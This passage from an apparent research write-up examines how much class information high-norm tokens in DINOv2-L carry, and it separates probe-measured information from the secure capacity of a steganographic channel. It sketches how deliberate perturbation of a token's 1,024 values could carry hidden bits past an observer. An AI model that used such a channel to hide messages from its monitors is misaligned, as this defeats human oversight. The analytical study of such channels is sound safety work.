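The minimum rises with the number of classes because a test can't reveal more bits than it takes to name the right answer. A token may also hold facts unrelated to the class, such as the brightness of the scene. Even for the class alone, the token probably holds more than the minimum. Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a wrong guess gives no hint about the right answer, but a probe that mistakes one dog breed for another has still narrowed the choice. A more powerful probe might also find information that a linear one misses.

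For the same reason, the table does not show that a high-norm token holds more total information than a central patch. The central patch may hold far more information about its own square of the image, which these tests do not measure.

None of these figures is the capacity of a hidden channel. The 7.8 bits describe the picture, and a sender cannot change them without changing the picture or the network. A deliberate code could instead slightly raise or lower each of the 1,024 numbers in a DINOv2-L token, which could in principle carry 1,024 bits. Later layers would disturb some of those changes, and an observer might notice others. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines secure capacity as the most information a sender can transmit while keeping the chances of error and detection arbitrarily small. A probe for dog breeds does not measure this for high-norm tokens, because their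 secure capacity depends on what the observer measures and whether a defender alters the tokens.
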